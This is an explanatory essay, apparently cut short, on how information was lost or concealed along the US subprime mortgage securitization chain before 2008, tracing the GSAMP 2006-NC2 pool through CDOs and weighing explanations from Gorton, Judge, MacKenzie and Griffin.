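# Who Knew What Along the US Mortgage Securitization Chain Before 2008

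## How home loans became CDOs and what each party could see

In mortgage securitization, a firm buys several thousand home loans, pools them, and sells investors securities that are claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. In the United States, securitization long involved mainly loans to people with good credit, on terms set by government-sponsored agencies. In the early 2000s it spread to subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit histories. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) puts subprime lending at $190 billion in 2001 and $600 billion in 2006, by which time lenders were selling on about three quarters of it.

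Banks and fund managers bought slices of mortgage-backed securities (MBS), pooled them, and sold slices of the new pool as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Worldwide sales of CDOs built from securitized debt of this kind totaled $176.6 billion in 2005 and $314.1 billion in 2006, according to industry figures reprinted in Gorton's *The Panic of 2007*.

When house prices stopped rising, many borrowers could no longer refinance and began to default, and the losses passed up through both layers. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2008 that the crisis would cost $1.4 trillion. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) attributes $770 billion of that to mortgage-backed securities, other asset-backed securities and CDOs. CDOs built from such securities accounted for $290 billion, more than any other class. These estimates date from the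 worst weeks of the crisis, so they are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

Eight or nine firms stood between the household and the investor, and most of them were paid to examine something. Ashcraft and Schuermann followed one pool of loans most of the way, so it is possible to say fairly precisely who saw what.

### From the borrower to the trust

The pool, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, held 3,949 subprime loans totaling $881 million. New Century Financial, then the country's second-largest subprime lender, made all of them in the second quarter of 2006.

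Just over half of the money was lent through one type of loan, the "2/28" with repayment spread over 40 years. Suppose a household borrows $225,000 on these terms, close to the pool's average loan of $223,221. For the first two years it pays 8.31 percent interest, or $1,566 a month. After that the rate follows a market index plus a fixed margin. Even if the index never moves, the payment rises by 18 percent in month 25 and reaches about $2,070 in month 31. A household that began by spending 40 percent of its income on the loan now spends nearly 53 percent. Ashcraft and Schuermann ask why anyone made such a loan, and think lenders probably expected the borrower to refinance before the payment rose. Gorton points out that a borrower could refinance only if the house had gained value, so the lender was in effect betting on house prices.

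A broker often brought the borrower to the lender, and the broker could earn more if the borrower accepted a higher interest rate. Only the broker and the lender dealt with the borrower before the loan was made. They could pick up soft information, which no form records, such as whether a stated income fits the job. New Century may not have gathered much of it, because the company's growth relied on FastQual, an internet system that took in applications and pre-approved them automatically. The company may have known only what someone had typed into the application.

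The originator earned fees from the borrower and a profit on the sale. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's example, a lender sells $100 million of loans for $102 million. At that rate, the household's $225,000 loan would bring in $4,500. A specialist lender had no deposits to lend, so until the sale it borrowed the money from a warehouse lender, usually a bank, which took the loans as collateral. If the bank advanced $9 for every $10 of loans, the originator had $22,500 of its own money in the household's loan. The warehouse lender examined the collateral to protect itself and asked for more when it had doubts. New Century failed to meet such a demand on March 2, 2007, and filed for bankruptcy a month later.

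A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the loans and acted as securitizer (Ashcraft and Schuermann say "arranger"). A securitizer was supposed to examine the lender: its accounts, underwriting guidelines, and managers and their backgrounds. It also relied on the lender's promises. New Century gave 26 assurances about the loans, including that none was in default and that all complied with the law, and agreed to buy back any loan that did not meet them. In the first fourteen months it bought back one, for $184,956. The buyback promise depended on New Century's ability to pay, and New Century was bankrupt before the pool was a year old.

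By this stage, each household was represented by a row of figures. The average credit score in the pool was 626, the average debt on a house was about 80 percent of its appraised value, and 90.7 percent of borrowers said that they lived in the house or would do so. The buyer of the securities could not tell from that last figure whether anyone had checked what the borrowers said.

Goldman's subsidiary sold the loans to the trust, a legal shell set up so that its assets would be protected if Goldman or New Century went bankrupt. After the sale, the originator and the securitizer no longer bore losses on the loans, except on any portion they kept or where an assurance they had given proved false. The trust paid for the loans by issuing securities and described them in a prospectus that anyone could read at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

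### Pools, tranches and the order of losses

Pooling loans spreads the losses from defaults across investors. Someone who owns a single loan may lose a large part of it, but someone who owns a thousandth share of 1,000 loans loses only 2 percent if 50 of them default and lose 40 cents on the dollar. Pooling protects investors against events that hit one household at a time, such as illness or divorce, but not against a cause that hits every household.

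Tranches then divide the pool's losses unequally. A $100 pool might be cut into a senior tranche of $80, a middle one of $15 and a junior one of $5. If the loans lose $4, the junior tranche bears all of it. If they lose $12, the junior tranche loses all $5, the middle one loses $7 and the senior one loses nothing. The senior holders lose money only when losses pass $20, and they accept the lowest interest in return for this safety.

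The New Century pool had seventeen tranches, which group by rating as follows.

| Rating | Number of tranches | Amount ($ million) | Share of the pool | Pool loss the tranches below can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 5 | 699.5 | 79.35% | 20.65% |
| AA | 3 | 81.1 | 9.20% | 11.45% |
| A | 3 | 43.2 | 4.90% | 6.55% |
| BBB | 3 | 30.4 | 3.45% | 3.10% |
| BB | 2 | 15.0 | 1.70% | 1.40% |
| Unrated | 1 | 12.3 | 1.40% | none |

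The loans paid 8.30 percent interest on average, while the trust's own interest, fees and hedging cost 6.19 percent. The difference, 2.11 percent a year at the start, gave investors further protection because it covered losses before any tranche did. The unrated tranche, which was the first to take any remaining losses, collected any of this interest left over. Its holders had received $16.1 million by August 2007, before the losses came, on a face value of $12.3 million. Ashcraft and Schuermann warn against reading this as a profit, since the holders had probably paid more than face value.

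The protection was also meant to grow. For about three years, repaid principal went only to the senior tranches, so as borrowers refinanced, the senior tranches shrank and the junior tranches became a larger share of the deal. Gorton compares two deals to show how much this depended on the housing market. In a 2005 deal, the protection below the lowest BBB tranche rose from 2.95 percent of the pool to 9.06 percent by early 2007. In a 2006 deal whose borrowers could not refinance, it fell from 1.60 to 1.10 percent.

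The BBB tranches were so thin that a few percentage points of extra pool losses could take one from full repayment to total loss. Ashcraft and Schuermann simulated a simplified version of the New Century deal under stress. The BBB tranche survived pool losses of 10 percent, defaulted in month 70 at 10.5 percent, and lost everything at 14 percent. They also projected losses for the real pool from its payment record up to August 2007. They got 8.58 percent with one method and 17.16 percent when they allowed for borrowers who could no longer refinance. In the simulation, the BBB tranche would survive the lower figure and lose everything at the higher one.

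### What a rating measured

Few investors worked through such simulations, and most read a letter grade instead. This grade, called a credit rating, is an agency's opinion of a debt's risk. Standard & Poor's rates how likely the debt is to go unpaid, while Moody's approach is closer to rating how much its holders should expect to lose. Grades run down from AAA, and those of BBB- or higher count as "investment grade".

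For a pool of mortgages the agency worked in two steps. It first estimated how probable each level of loss was, from the characteristics of the loans, the record of the lender and the state of the local economy. Each grade has a default probability, *p*. The agency looked for the level of protection *C* at which

Pr(pool loss > *C*) = *p*.

A higher grade means a smaller *p* and so a larger *C*. In the second step, the agency simulated the trust's cash flows to see how much of *C* the surplus interest could supply. In one Moody's example, the AAA tranche needed protection against a loss of 22.5 percent. Surplus interest provided 9.25 percentage points of that protection, and the tranches below had to provide the other 13.25.

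Moody's and Standard & Poor's both rated the New Century tranches and agreed on every one. The securitizer paid for the ratings, for which Standard & Poor's charged up to 0.12 percent of the dollar amount, or up to about $1 million for this pool. The agencies modeled the loans as described to them, so their models could not detect errors in the descriptions, and they did only limited checks of their own on the lender and the securitizer.

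MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74 percent of American fund managers could not buy anything below a minimum rating. Ratings also let buyers compare a tranche with a company bond of the same grade just by checking which paid more interest. MacKenzie thinks the market would have stayed quite small if every buyer had needed to understand the models. This seems right, because ratings let people buy securities without examining them.

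### The second layer

Public records clearly trace the New Century pool as far as the trust's securities. The next step described here is what usually happened in such deals. Investors were reluctant to buy BBB tranches, which Gorton suggests may have been because the tranches looked so thin, and CDOs bought them. A "mezzanine" CDO held mostly BBB tranches, while a "high-grade" CDO held mostly tranches rated A or better.

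Suppose a mezzanine CDO buys $1 million of BBB tranche from each of 100 pools and issues tranches of its own. In the typical structure that Gorton reproduces from the bank UBS, $76 million of the $100 million would be rated AAA, including a super-senior tranche of $62 million that ranks above the other AAA tranche. If ten of the pools suffer losses of 14 percent, which wipe out their BBB tranches, the CDO loses about $10 million, and its lower tranches absorb the loss. If all 100 pools suffer such losses, the CDO's AAA tranches are wiped out too. The AAA ratings therefore depended on an assumption about default correlation, the extent to which the pools would fail together.

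Tracing a CDO back to its individual loans was laborious. A hundred pools the size of New Century's contain nearly 400,000 loans. The CDO's manager could often trade part of the portfolio, for example a tenth each year for the first three years, so the holdings kept changing. Tranches of other CDOs made up 6 percent of a typical mezzanine CDO and 19 percent of a typical high-grade one.

Derivatives complicated matters further. A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. One side pays a yearly premium and the other covers the losses, and neither needs to own the debt. In mid-2006, the ABX, an index of the cost of such insurance, set the rate for BBB tranches at 1.33 percent. At that rate, the buyer of protection on $10 million of a BBB tranche pays $133,000 a year. If the tranche loses half its value, the seller pays $5 million.

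A synthetic CDO sells protection on mortgage securities instead of buying them, collects the premiums, and passes the losses to its investors. Several CDOs could therefore take on the risk of the same BBB tranche. According to Federal Reserve figures that Gorton cites, securitizers issued $15.7 billion of BBB subprime tranches in 2006, and mezzanine CDOs took on exposure to $30.3 billion of them, nearly twice the amount issued. Gorton points out that this created no net risk, because the buyer of protection gains what the seller loses. It did make the losers harder to find. For example, a bank might borrow at 0.05 percent above the market rate, buy an AAA CDO tranche that paid 0.30 percent above it, and insure the tranche for 0.15 percent, keeping 0.10 percent. The tranche then appeared on the bank's books, but the insurer bore the risk.

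### The servicer and the final investor

The household made its payments to a servicer. This was New Century until August 2006, when Ocwen, a specialist firm, took over collecting the money, pursuing late payers and handling foreclosures. Ocwen's fee was 0.50 percent of the balance a year, or about $4.4 million. Wells Fargo supervised Ocwen as master servicer. The servicer was the first to learn that a borrower had stopped paying, but the trustee, Deutsche Bank, reported missed payments to investors every month, and outsiders could read the figures after a free registration. By August 2007 loans in foreclosure made up 7.60 percent of the pool's remaining balance.

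The final investors were banks, insurers, money market funds and pension funds. Ashcraft and Schuermann describe one pension fund, the Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund, which had a portfolio of $11.2 billion. It seems to have raised its holdings of mortgage securities without government backing from $245 million at the end of 2005 to $740 million a year later. Outside managers ran all of its money. The fund required them to buy nothing rated below BBB- and to keep the average rating at A or above, and it judged them against an index and their peers.

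A holder of the New Century tranches could at least read that pool's monthly figures. The holder of a CDO tranche received a list of securities, each backed by its own pool, and in Gorton's view could not in practice trace the exposure down to the loans. This is informed testimony, since he tests no hypothesis in the paper and draws partly on his own and his colleagues' experience. The table sets out each party's position.

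| Party | Paid for | Examined | Passed on | Never received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Bringing in a borrower | The borrower, in person or by telephone | The application | Nothing it needed for its fee |
| Originator | Making the loan and selling it | Credit score, appraisal, stated income | The loan, a record of it, and assurances | Full proof of income, for about two in five subprime borrowers in 2006 |
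| Warehouse lender | Lending until the sale | The loans as collateral | Cash, and calls for more collateral | The originator's knowledge of the borrower |
| Securitizer | Assembling and selling the deal | The lender's accounts, guidelines and managers | Pool data and a prospectus | Soft information about borrowers |
| Trust | Nothing; it followed preset rules | Nothing | Payments and, through its trustee, monthly reports | Any means of judging a loan |
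| Rating agency | An opinion, at the securitizer's expense | Pool data, through a model | A letter grade and its published criteria | The results of a full check on lender and loans |
| Servicer | Collecting payments | Who was paying and who was not | Money and arrears data | The names of those who finally bore the losses |
| CDO manager | Choosing and trading the portfolio | Ratings, yields and portfolio limits | New tranches and a list of holdings | A workable view of the loans below |
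| Asset manager and investor | Returns above a benchmark | The rating and the interest on offer | The capital for the whole chain | A route from the CDO tranche back to the household |

Ashcraft and Schuermann sort the gaps between these parties into seven "frictions", each of which had some safeguard:

1. Between borrower and originator: the lender could talk an inexperienced borrower into a harmful loan. Lending laws were the safeguard.
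2. Between originator and securitizer: the originator knew more about the borrower, and could join in a false application. Against this stood the securitizer's checks and the promise to buy loans back.
3. Between the securitizer and the warehouse lender, rating agency and asset manager: the securitizer could sell the bad loans and keep the good ones. Lenders demanded extra collateral, and buyers trusted to reputation and to checks of their own.
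4. Between borrower and servicer: a borrower close to foreclosure has little reason to look after the house. Servicers collected tax and insurance money in advance.
5. Between the servicer and the investors and rating agencies: a servicer earns more the longer a loan lasts, and may delay foreclosure or inflate its expenses. A master servicer watched over it, and the agencies graded its work.
6. Between investor and asset manager: the investor cannot see how hard the manager looks. Mandates and benchmarks took the place of seeing.
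7. Between investor and rating agency: the investor cannot tell whether the agency's model is sound, or whether its errors are honest. The safeguards were the agency's reputation and its published criteria.

"Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit" attributes the crisis to five of the seven information gaps it identifies, leaving out the two that involve loan servicers, and argues that one gap widened the next. Asset managers who did their own research were the first to buy subprime securities, because these paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating. Rivals whose returns had fallen behind bought them too, without doing the research. Once buyers stopped checking, securitizers had less reason to check the originators. Eventually only the rating agencies' models restrained lending, and lenders learned to make loans whose risk the models underestimated.

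The sequence is persuasive, but it doesn't settle the cause. "Friction" covers quite different failings, those of a buyer who lacked information, a seller who hid it and a manager who didn't care to look. The list also stops at the buyer of mortgage-backed securities and includes no friction specific to CDOs, although CDOs produced the largest single class of loss.

There are four competing explanations. The first is that the division of labor scattered knowledge so widely that no firm could add up the risk, even if each did its own part honestly. The second is that people inside the chain knew how bad the loans were and hid this from the buyers. The third is that insiders and outsiders made the same mistake, because hardly anyone expected house prices to fall so far across the whole country. The fourth is that buyers could have looked, but their pay, their mandates and bank capital rules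 gave them reasons not to.

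## The view that divided knowledge hid the risk

People who hold the first view point to the chain's division of labor. A lender could judge a borrower without asking who would own the loan a year later, and an insurer could cover a CDO tranche without seeing a mortgage application. They think honesty and competence would not have been enough to reveal the risk, though they need not think that everyone was honest or competent.

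"Divided knowledge" can mean several different failures, which writers on the crisis often conflate. Information may be lost when a loan is sold, as when a lender doubts a borrower's stated income but passes on only the figures. Or the information may survive but be scattered among firms. An insurer, for example, knows which tranches it has covered but not how much cover its rivals have sold on the same loans. Or one firm may have access to all the information but find that assembling it would cost more than the firm stands to earn. Better loan records would help with the first problem and a central register of holdings with the second, but neither would do much for a buyer who already had the data and couldn't afford to analyze it.

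### What each sale left behind

*The Subprime Panic* (Gorton 2008), a shorter version of *The Panic of 2007*, describes information as "lost" both to CDO investors, who could not trace a tranche back to its loans, and to lenders, who knew the loans but could not work out the value of a CDO from them. At each sale, a firm combined many separate judgments into one product, and those judgments were too complex to pass on. Buyers relied instead on things such as the seller's own stake in the deal or a long relationship between banker and client.

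Relying on such arrangements is normal, as Gorton says, though the subprime chain was unusually long. But a relationship gives the buyer a reason to trust the seller without giving an estimate of the loss, so a buyer who stops trusting the seller has no other way to judge the risk.

The legal scholar Kathryn Judge examined why each added layer made this worse. Judge (2012), in *Fragmentation Nodes*, uses that term for the web of contracts that comes into being each time a firm turns a pool of assets into securities. An MBS is one node, and a CDO built on it is another. Judge finds four sources of complexity in them:

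- Many investors hold small claims on the same loans.
- The size and timing of each claim depend on later events. In one typical arrangement that Gorton describes, total losses above 3.5 percent of the pool in the first four years would delay or stop repayments of principal to the lower tranches.
- Different classes of investor have opposed interests in how a servicer treats a late payer.
- Every further node puts the investor another step away from the loan.

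Each of these steps slightly changed a structure that people already accepted. In Judge's account, this is why neither regulators nor market participants looked harder at the result.

The same features also did damage unrelated to knowledge. A bank that owns a troubled loan can lower the payments if it would lose less that way than by foreclosing. Once hundreds of investors with conflicting claims own the loan, nobody can easily change its terms, which Judge calls "stickiness". The extra foreclosures that resulted pushed house prices down further and caused more defaults. Partly for this reason, Judge thinks disclosure would not be enough and suggests shortening the chain, for example by taxing deals that stack one node on another.

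### Losses that nobody could locate

Gorton's larger argument is that the dealer banks and CDO managers who built the structures understood them and the institutional investors did not, but neither group knew where the losses would fall. He bases this argument on an analysis of the securities themselves.

CDOs spread the risk of the BBB tranches across buyers around the world, and derivatives then moved some of it again. The bank in the earlier example, which bought an AAA tranche and insured it, was making a "negative basis" trade. The basis is the price of the insurance minus the extra interest the tranche pays, here 0.15 minus 0.30 percent, and the trade is attractive when the basis is well below zero. The bank could book all the expected future profit at once. An outsider who found the tranche on the bank's books would not know who had insured it, and Gorton could find no figure for how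 many such trades existed. The risk could also return to the bank if the insurer could not pay. UBS traced about a tenth of its 2007 losses on super-senior tranches to positions it had insured in this way.

Other tranches went to structured investment vehicles (SIVs), companies that banks sponsored but kept off their own balance sheets. A SIV borrowed short-term to buy highly rated long-term securities and kept the difference in interest. It had to revalue its portfolio daily or weekly and cut its borrowing if values fell. SIVs held about $400 billion in August 2007.

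That month the rating agency Standard & Poor's reviewed the SIVs' holdings. Subprime and home-equity securities made up 2.01 percent, and CDOs of asset-backed securities 0.28 percent. Even if every one of those securities had become worthless, the loss would have been about $9 billion out of $400 billion. Lenders still stopped renewing their loans to SIVs, and the sector practically disappeared. Gorton's explanation is that investors didn't know enough about what any particular SIV held to be sure that it was one of the safe ones. Two SIVs did hold much more subprime debt than the rest.

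This is the best evidence for his view, but the averages were public, so lenders ran from SIVs that a rating agency had just described as well diversified. Gorton suggests one possible reason, which is that financial firms accounted for 41.5 percent of what the SIVs held, and nobody knew what those firms had on their own books.

The fear then spread to the repo market, where banks borrow cash for short periods, often overnight, with securities as collateral. Lenders began to refuse all structured securities, even those with no subprime loans in them, because they might be unable to sell the collateral if they had to seize it. Lending against these securities probably dried up while lending against government bonds continued. Gorton's claim that the repo market "almost completely disappeared" in August 2007 seems too strong. By figures he also cites, the main dealers' repo business averaged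 $7.06 trillion in early 2008, 21.5 percent more than a year before.

Divided knowledge explains well how limited losses became a general panic, but it explains much less about why firms took on the exposure. Gorton writes that people widely understood that the chain depended on house prices and that prices were probably a bubble, but had no shared view of when prices would turn or what would follow. By his account, the ABX index later supplied a public price for subprime risk without revealing who held it. So firms could see that losses were possible, but not how large their own or their partners' losses were.

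Gorton also uses insiders' losses to argue against the rival idea that lenders and banks passed on all the risk and so stopped caring. Merrill Lynch reported net losses of $3.2 billion on its US subprime loans and related securities in 2007, about half of it on the lowest slices of mortgage deals. These losses show that sellers kept some risk, but not whether they failed to see the danger or saw it and misjudged it.

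### What it cost to look through a CDO

Some of the missing information was for sale. For *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, Hardie and MacKenzie (2014) drew on 104 interviews with 90 people in and around the market. One interviewee told them about Intex, software that few outsiders had heard of. A bank building an MBS or CDO wrote the security's payment rules into an Intex file. A buyer could then enter assumptions about defaults and early repayments and see how much money would reach each tranche.

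Hardie and MacKenzie compared the income from owning a tranche with the number of loans beneath it. They took the highest-yielding AAA tranche from each of three actual deals and assumed that a buyer borrowed $100 million to invest in it. The third deal was a "CDO-squared", whose pool consisted of tranches of other CDOs.

| | MBS | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest above the cost of borrowing | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
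| Yearly income on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Loans underneath | 4,507 | about 352,000 | about 19.6 million |
| Income per loan | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

All the layers together could earn no more than borrowers paid. A new layer could raise the yield on its own top tranche only by adding complexity, and the complexity grew far faster than the yield. Hardie and MacKenzie call this a "lemon-squeezing problem."

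Analysts were short of time as well as money. Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees said that even a rough price for an MBS required 100,000 Intex runs, each with different assumptions. At ten seconds a run, a hundred machines could finish in about three hours. A single run of a CDO that modeled the underlying loans took hours, and one interviewee would leave it running overnight. At eight hours a run, 100,000 runs would take a thousand machines more than a month. All the tranches of a new MBS often sold in under four hours, so analysts ran a base case and a few bad scenarios, or skipped the loans and worked from the ratings. Some CDOs also held tranches of each other, and these loops made even one run practically impossible.

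Loans were checked more carefully before CDOs took over, when specialist investors bought the middle tranches of mortgage deals. The specialists earned enough to study the electronic loan records, and sellers gave them time to do it. Buyers of the safer tranches relied on this work without paying for it. The checking stopped when CDOs outbid the specialists by accepting lower interest and less time to review the loans.

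In a better-known estimate, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, put the reading at about 200 pages for an MBS investor and more than a billion for the buyer of a CDO-squared (*Rethinking the financial network*, 2009). The second figure is hard to reproduce. The CDO-squared in the table contained 56 CDOs, and if each held up to 88 securities with 200 pages apiece, the total is about a million pages, which is still more than anyone would read.

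The cost argument has limits. The 19.6 million loans would be nearly half of all US mortgages, so many were probably counted several times, and a firm has to analyze a shared pool only once. A larger buyer could also spread the cost of the analysis over a larger investment. According to one interviewee, Goldman Sachs ran a shortened form of the loan-level analysis on a "computer farm" in New Jersey. Citigroup did its loan-level analysis late. It told regulators in late 2007 that it had left its AAA CDOs out of a capital calculation, and then needed several months to go through the individual mortgages.

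Pricing a tranche precisely is a different task from noticing that it could fail. An investor who wondered what a nationwide fall in house prices would do needed only one overnight computer run. Hardie and MacKenzie themselves say that a buyer of MBS could have learned enough from a clearer picture of subprime lending in, say, California or Florida. The amount of computing required explains why CDO prices were rough, but not why the few bad scenarios that analysts ran were so mild.

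Investors may also have liked securities that nobody examined. Judge (2021), in *The New Mechanisms of Market Inefficiency*, argues that "safe" assets depend on arrangements that encourage faith in the underlying assets and discourage anyone from investigating them. If so, the difficulty of examining these securities was part of their appeal, and this explanation overlaps with the view that buyers had reasons not to look.

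### How a seller could hide bad assets from a careful buyer

The argument so far does not require anyone to be dishonest. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) show that when the seller knows something buyers don't, securitization can make the problem worse. Economists had usually thought of it as a cure, because the seller keeps the slice whose value depends on private knowledge and sells the part that is safe either way.

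In their example, a seller builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of mortgages and knows that some are bad, or "lemons". The remaining numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there are 100 lemons and each CDO holds 100 classes, so an even mix would put about ten lemons in each CDO. The seller instead puts twenty into each of 50 chosen CDOs. Suppose also that every lemon fails, that each other class fails independently with probability one half, and that investors lose their money if more than 65 classes in their CDO fail.

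- In an evenly mixed CDO, the expected number of failures is 10 + 90/2 = 55, with a standard deviation of √(90/4), or about 4.7. The chance of more than 65 failures is about 1.3 percent.
- In a rigged CDO, the expected number is 20 + 80/2 = 60, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The chance is about 11 percent.

Ten extra lemons in a hundred make the loss about eight times as likely, because the tranche's payout depends on whether the number of failures crosses a threshold.

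The buyers can see exactly which classes each CDO holds. These holdings can be drawn as a diagram with the CDOs on one side, the classes on the other, and a line from each CDO to every class it holds. The rigged CDOs and the lemons have slightly more lines between them than chance would produce. Searching for such a group is called the densest-subgraph problem. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 CDOs out of 1,000, and nobody knows a shortcut that reliably finds the rigged ones when the excess of lines is small.

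The result rests on several assumptions. The seller knows which asset classes are lemons, while the buyers know at most how many there are. One seller makes many CDOs out of overlapping assets and freely chooses which assets go into each. The tranches pay according to a threshold. The seller must also avoid concentrating the lemons so crudely that simple counts would reveal them. Finally, the search has to be as hard as computer scientists believe, which no one has proved. The model's other assumptions favor the buyers, who know almost everything relevant about assets that behave very simply but still cannot find the fair price.

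This proof shows that such hiding is possible but offers no evidence that anyone did it. It also fits poorly with the view that divided knowledge hid the risk, because the seller knows about the risk and conceals it. Such hiding matters less in a crisis like this one, because if falling house prices damage nearly every pool, it makes little difference how a seller has arranged the worst ones. Hardie and MacKenzie add that banks that owned mortgage lenders and built CDOs lost heavily on the AAA tranches of their own deals, despite any secret knowledge they had.

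### Structural secrecy and normal accidents

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy, or ignorance that nobody plans, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. They reported it, but each level of management received a shorter summary than the level below and judged the risk from that. Specialists in one area could not easily assess the work of another. In Vaughan's account, the division of labor kept the people who decided on the launch from seeing how serious the problem was, though nobody set out to hide it.

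The idea fits a rating agency or a large bank fairly well, and MacKenzie's research on separate rating teams is directly relevant. It fits the chain as a whole less well, because the engineers and managers Vaughan studied all wanted the shuttle to fly safely, while a lender selling a doubtful loan could profit by keeping quiet about it. Both organizational structure and self-interest can keep people from sharing what they know, so we can't infer which was the cause from their silence alone.

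Two chapters of *Markets on Trial*, a 2010 collection on the sociology of the crisis, differ on whether the mortgage meltdown was a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term in the 1980s for disasters in systems whose parts interact in ways their operators can't foresee, and where trouble spreads faster than anyone can step in. He had in mind nuclear plants and chemical works. Donald Palmer and Michael Maher argue that the meltdown fits this description, because layers of securities and derivatives obscured how the parts of mortgage finance interacted, and short-term borrowing left no slack once defaults rose.

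Perrow rejected this use of his theory. In his chapter "The Meltdown Was Not an Accident", he argues that leading bankers and officials knew the dangers to their firms and the public and went ahead because they profited. They had also helped to remove the rules that might have stopped them. He thinks complexity and speed made deception easier and the damage wider but did not cause the meltdown.

Much of the disagreement is about which event needs explaining. The SIV runs look very much like a normal accident, since lenders fled vehicles that held hardly any subprime debt. The build-up of exposure took years, long enough for executives to step in, and they designed some of the complexity themselves. Perrow's argument is stronger for the build-up, provided he can show what particular people knew. A general belief that house prices were too high would not be enough, because an executive could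 hold it without knowing how much of the loss would fall on his own firm.

### What the view predicts

If divided knowledge hid the risk, firms that saw several links of the chain should have behaved differently from firms that saw only one. A bank that owned a lender, pooled its loans and built CDOs from the securities should have cut its exposure earlier or demanded better loans. The losses such banks took on their own CDOs count against the view, unless knowledge was just as divided inside the bank. It may have been, but a defender of the view then has to show which department knew what, because otherwise no result could count against it.

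A firm can also take part in many deals without having a wide view. Leaver found that most of the managers in a sample of CDOs ran only one or two of them, while one small Delaware law firm had a part in 79 percent of those issued in dollars. A fair test of whether divided knowledge hid the risk needs firms that took part in many deals and also had the loan data and money at stake.

Joining the data should also have revealed the risk, and much of it could be joined. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) uses a database, published by the hedge fund Pershing Square Capital Management, that lists all the assets underlying 528 CDOs and CDO-squareds issued from 2005 through 2007. The database includes deals from 2007, so it came too late for most buyers. But someone who had compiled such a list in 2006 and linked it to the loan records should have seen the same kinds of loans under one CDO after another.

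Someone who combined the data from every link in the chain could have reached different conclusions, depending on how the knowledge had been divided. If lenders never recorded their doubts about borrowers, the combined data would have made the loans look healthier than they were. If cost was the obstacle to combining the data, the people who looked hardest should have been those with the most to gain and no deadline, such as hedge funds betting on a fall. If analysts combined everything but found little risk because they assumed house prices would keep rising, their mistake was about house prices, and sharing more information would not have corrected it.

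## The view that insiders knew and concealed it

Before buying a pool of loans, a securitizer usually paid another firm to check a sample of the loan files against the lender's rules and write a report on what it found, a step called due diligence. People who hold this view think securitizers learned from these reports how many loans were bad, sold the securities anyway and kept the reports from the buyers.

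*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2021), a research survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, makes the broadest academic case for this view. John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas, concludes that conflicts of interest, misreporting and fraud were central to the crisis. He discloses his stake in the question. One of his companies has advised the US Justice Department and private parties on mortgage fraud and credit ratings, and another is a party to lawsuits against banks. He calls his reasoning "abductive", meaning that he looks for the account that best fits many separate studies, most of which can't firmly establish cause and effect.

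### What each party had to gain

Griffin starts with financial incentives. Everyone in the chain depended directly or indirectly on the securitizer for new business, and a securitizer could earn more by selling a bad pool as a good one than by selling a good pool.

Originators earned their money from the volume of loans they made. A common form of misreporting was to leave out a second mortgage. Suppose a household buys a $225,000 house with a first loan of $180,000 and a second of $45,000. The investor's data show a debt of 80 percent of the house's value, but the true figure is 100 percent, so any fall in price leaves the household owing more than the house is worth. Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana found in earlier work that the same lender had made both loans in about two thirds of such cases, so it almost certainly knew about the second. The lenders that misreported most also gained market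 share until 2006, when early defaults caused them to fail.

Some other false statements seem to have come from borrowers. Lenders did not differ systematically in how many of their borrowers falsely claimed they would live in the house, which suggests the borrowers made up the claim themselves. Griffin thinks lenders and securitizers should still have noticed, because they checked the files.

Appraisers got their work from loan officers or brokers, who gave less repeat business to those who valued a house below the agreed price. About 45 percent of appraisals matched the sale price exactly. A match does not prove that the appraisal was too high, but appraisals were most inflated where the loan came to a round share of the house's value, such as 80 percent, and more of those loans defaulted. More than 11,000 appraisers signed a petition against pressure from lenders, so many people in the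 trade knew about this part of the problem.

A rating agency could lose a securitizer's business to a rival, and Griffin cites evidence that the agencies raised CDO ratings beyond what their models supported. CDO managers were supposed to choose assets independently, but stand-alone managers who accepted the worst MBS tranches later received more deals from the banks. Managers whose firms had other lines of business tended to be more selective.

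Griffin argues that a bank might risk its reputation for a few years' profit. Buyers can't tell how good a complex security is until a crisis comes, so the profit from overstating its quality may exceed the value of a good reputation. If most banks are found out at the same time, clients also have few better ones to turn to. He and two colleagues studied 14,315 deals and found that those of the most reputable banks did worse than the rest. By 2010 the reputable banks' MBS had lost 30 percent of their principal on average, and their CDOs 75 percent. This undermines the idea that reputation kept sellers honest, although reputable banks' deals might also have done worse because those banks were more confident about housing.

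### What Clayton found and who saw it

Incentives show only that people had reasons to keep quiet. Better evidence of what they knew comes from Clayton Holdings, a large due-diligence firm. In *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, Beal (2010) described the firm's work under oath to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis.

The client, often an investment bank, chose a sample, generally 10 to 20 percent of the pool. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the lender's guidelines, the client's own limits, the law and the electronic data, and then graded the loan:

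- Grade 1 loans met the guidelines.
- Grade 2 loans missed them but had strengths that made up for it.
- Grade 3 loans missed them and had no sufficient strengths.

The lender saw the results and could improve a grade by supplying missing documents. The lender and the client then discussed the remaining grade 3 loans by telephone, usually without Clayton, and settled the price. The client could also waive a loan, accepting it despite its grade. Clayton began recording waivers under a separate code in late 2005.

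Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, gave the commission the totals, which the trade publication HousingWire reported. The firm reviewed more than 911,000 loans from early 2006 to mid-2007. It found that 54 percent met the guidelines and about 18 percent had minor faults but remained eligible. It rejected the other 28 percent, or roughly 255,000 loans. Clients waived the rejections for 39 percent of those, about 99,000 loans, or one in nine of all those reviewed.

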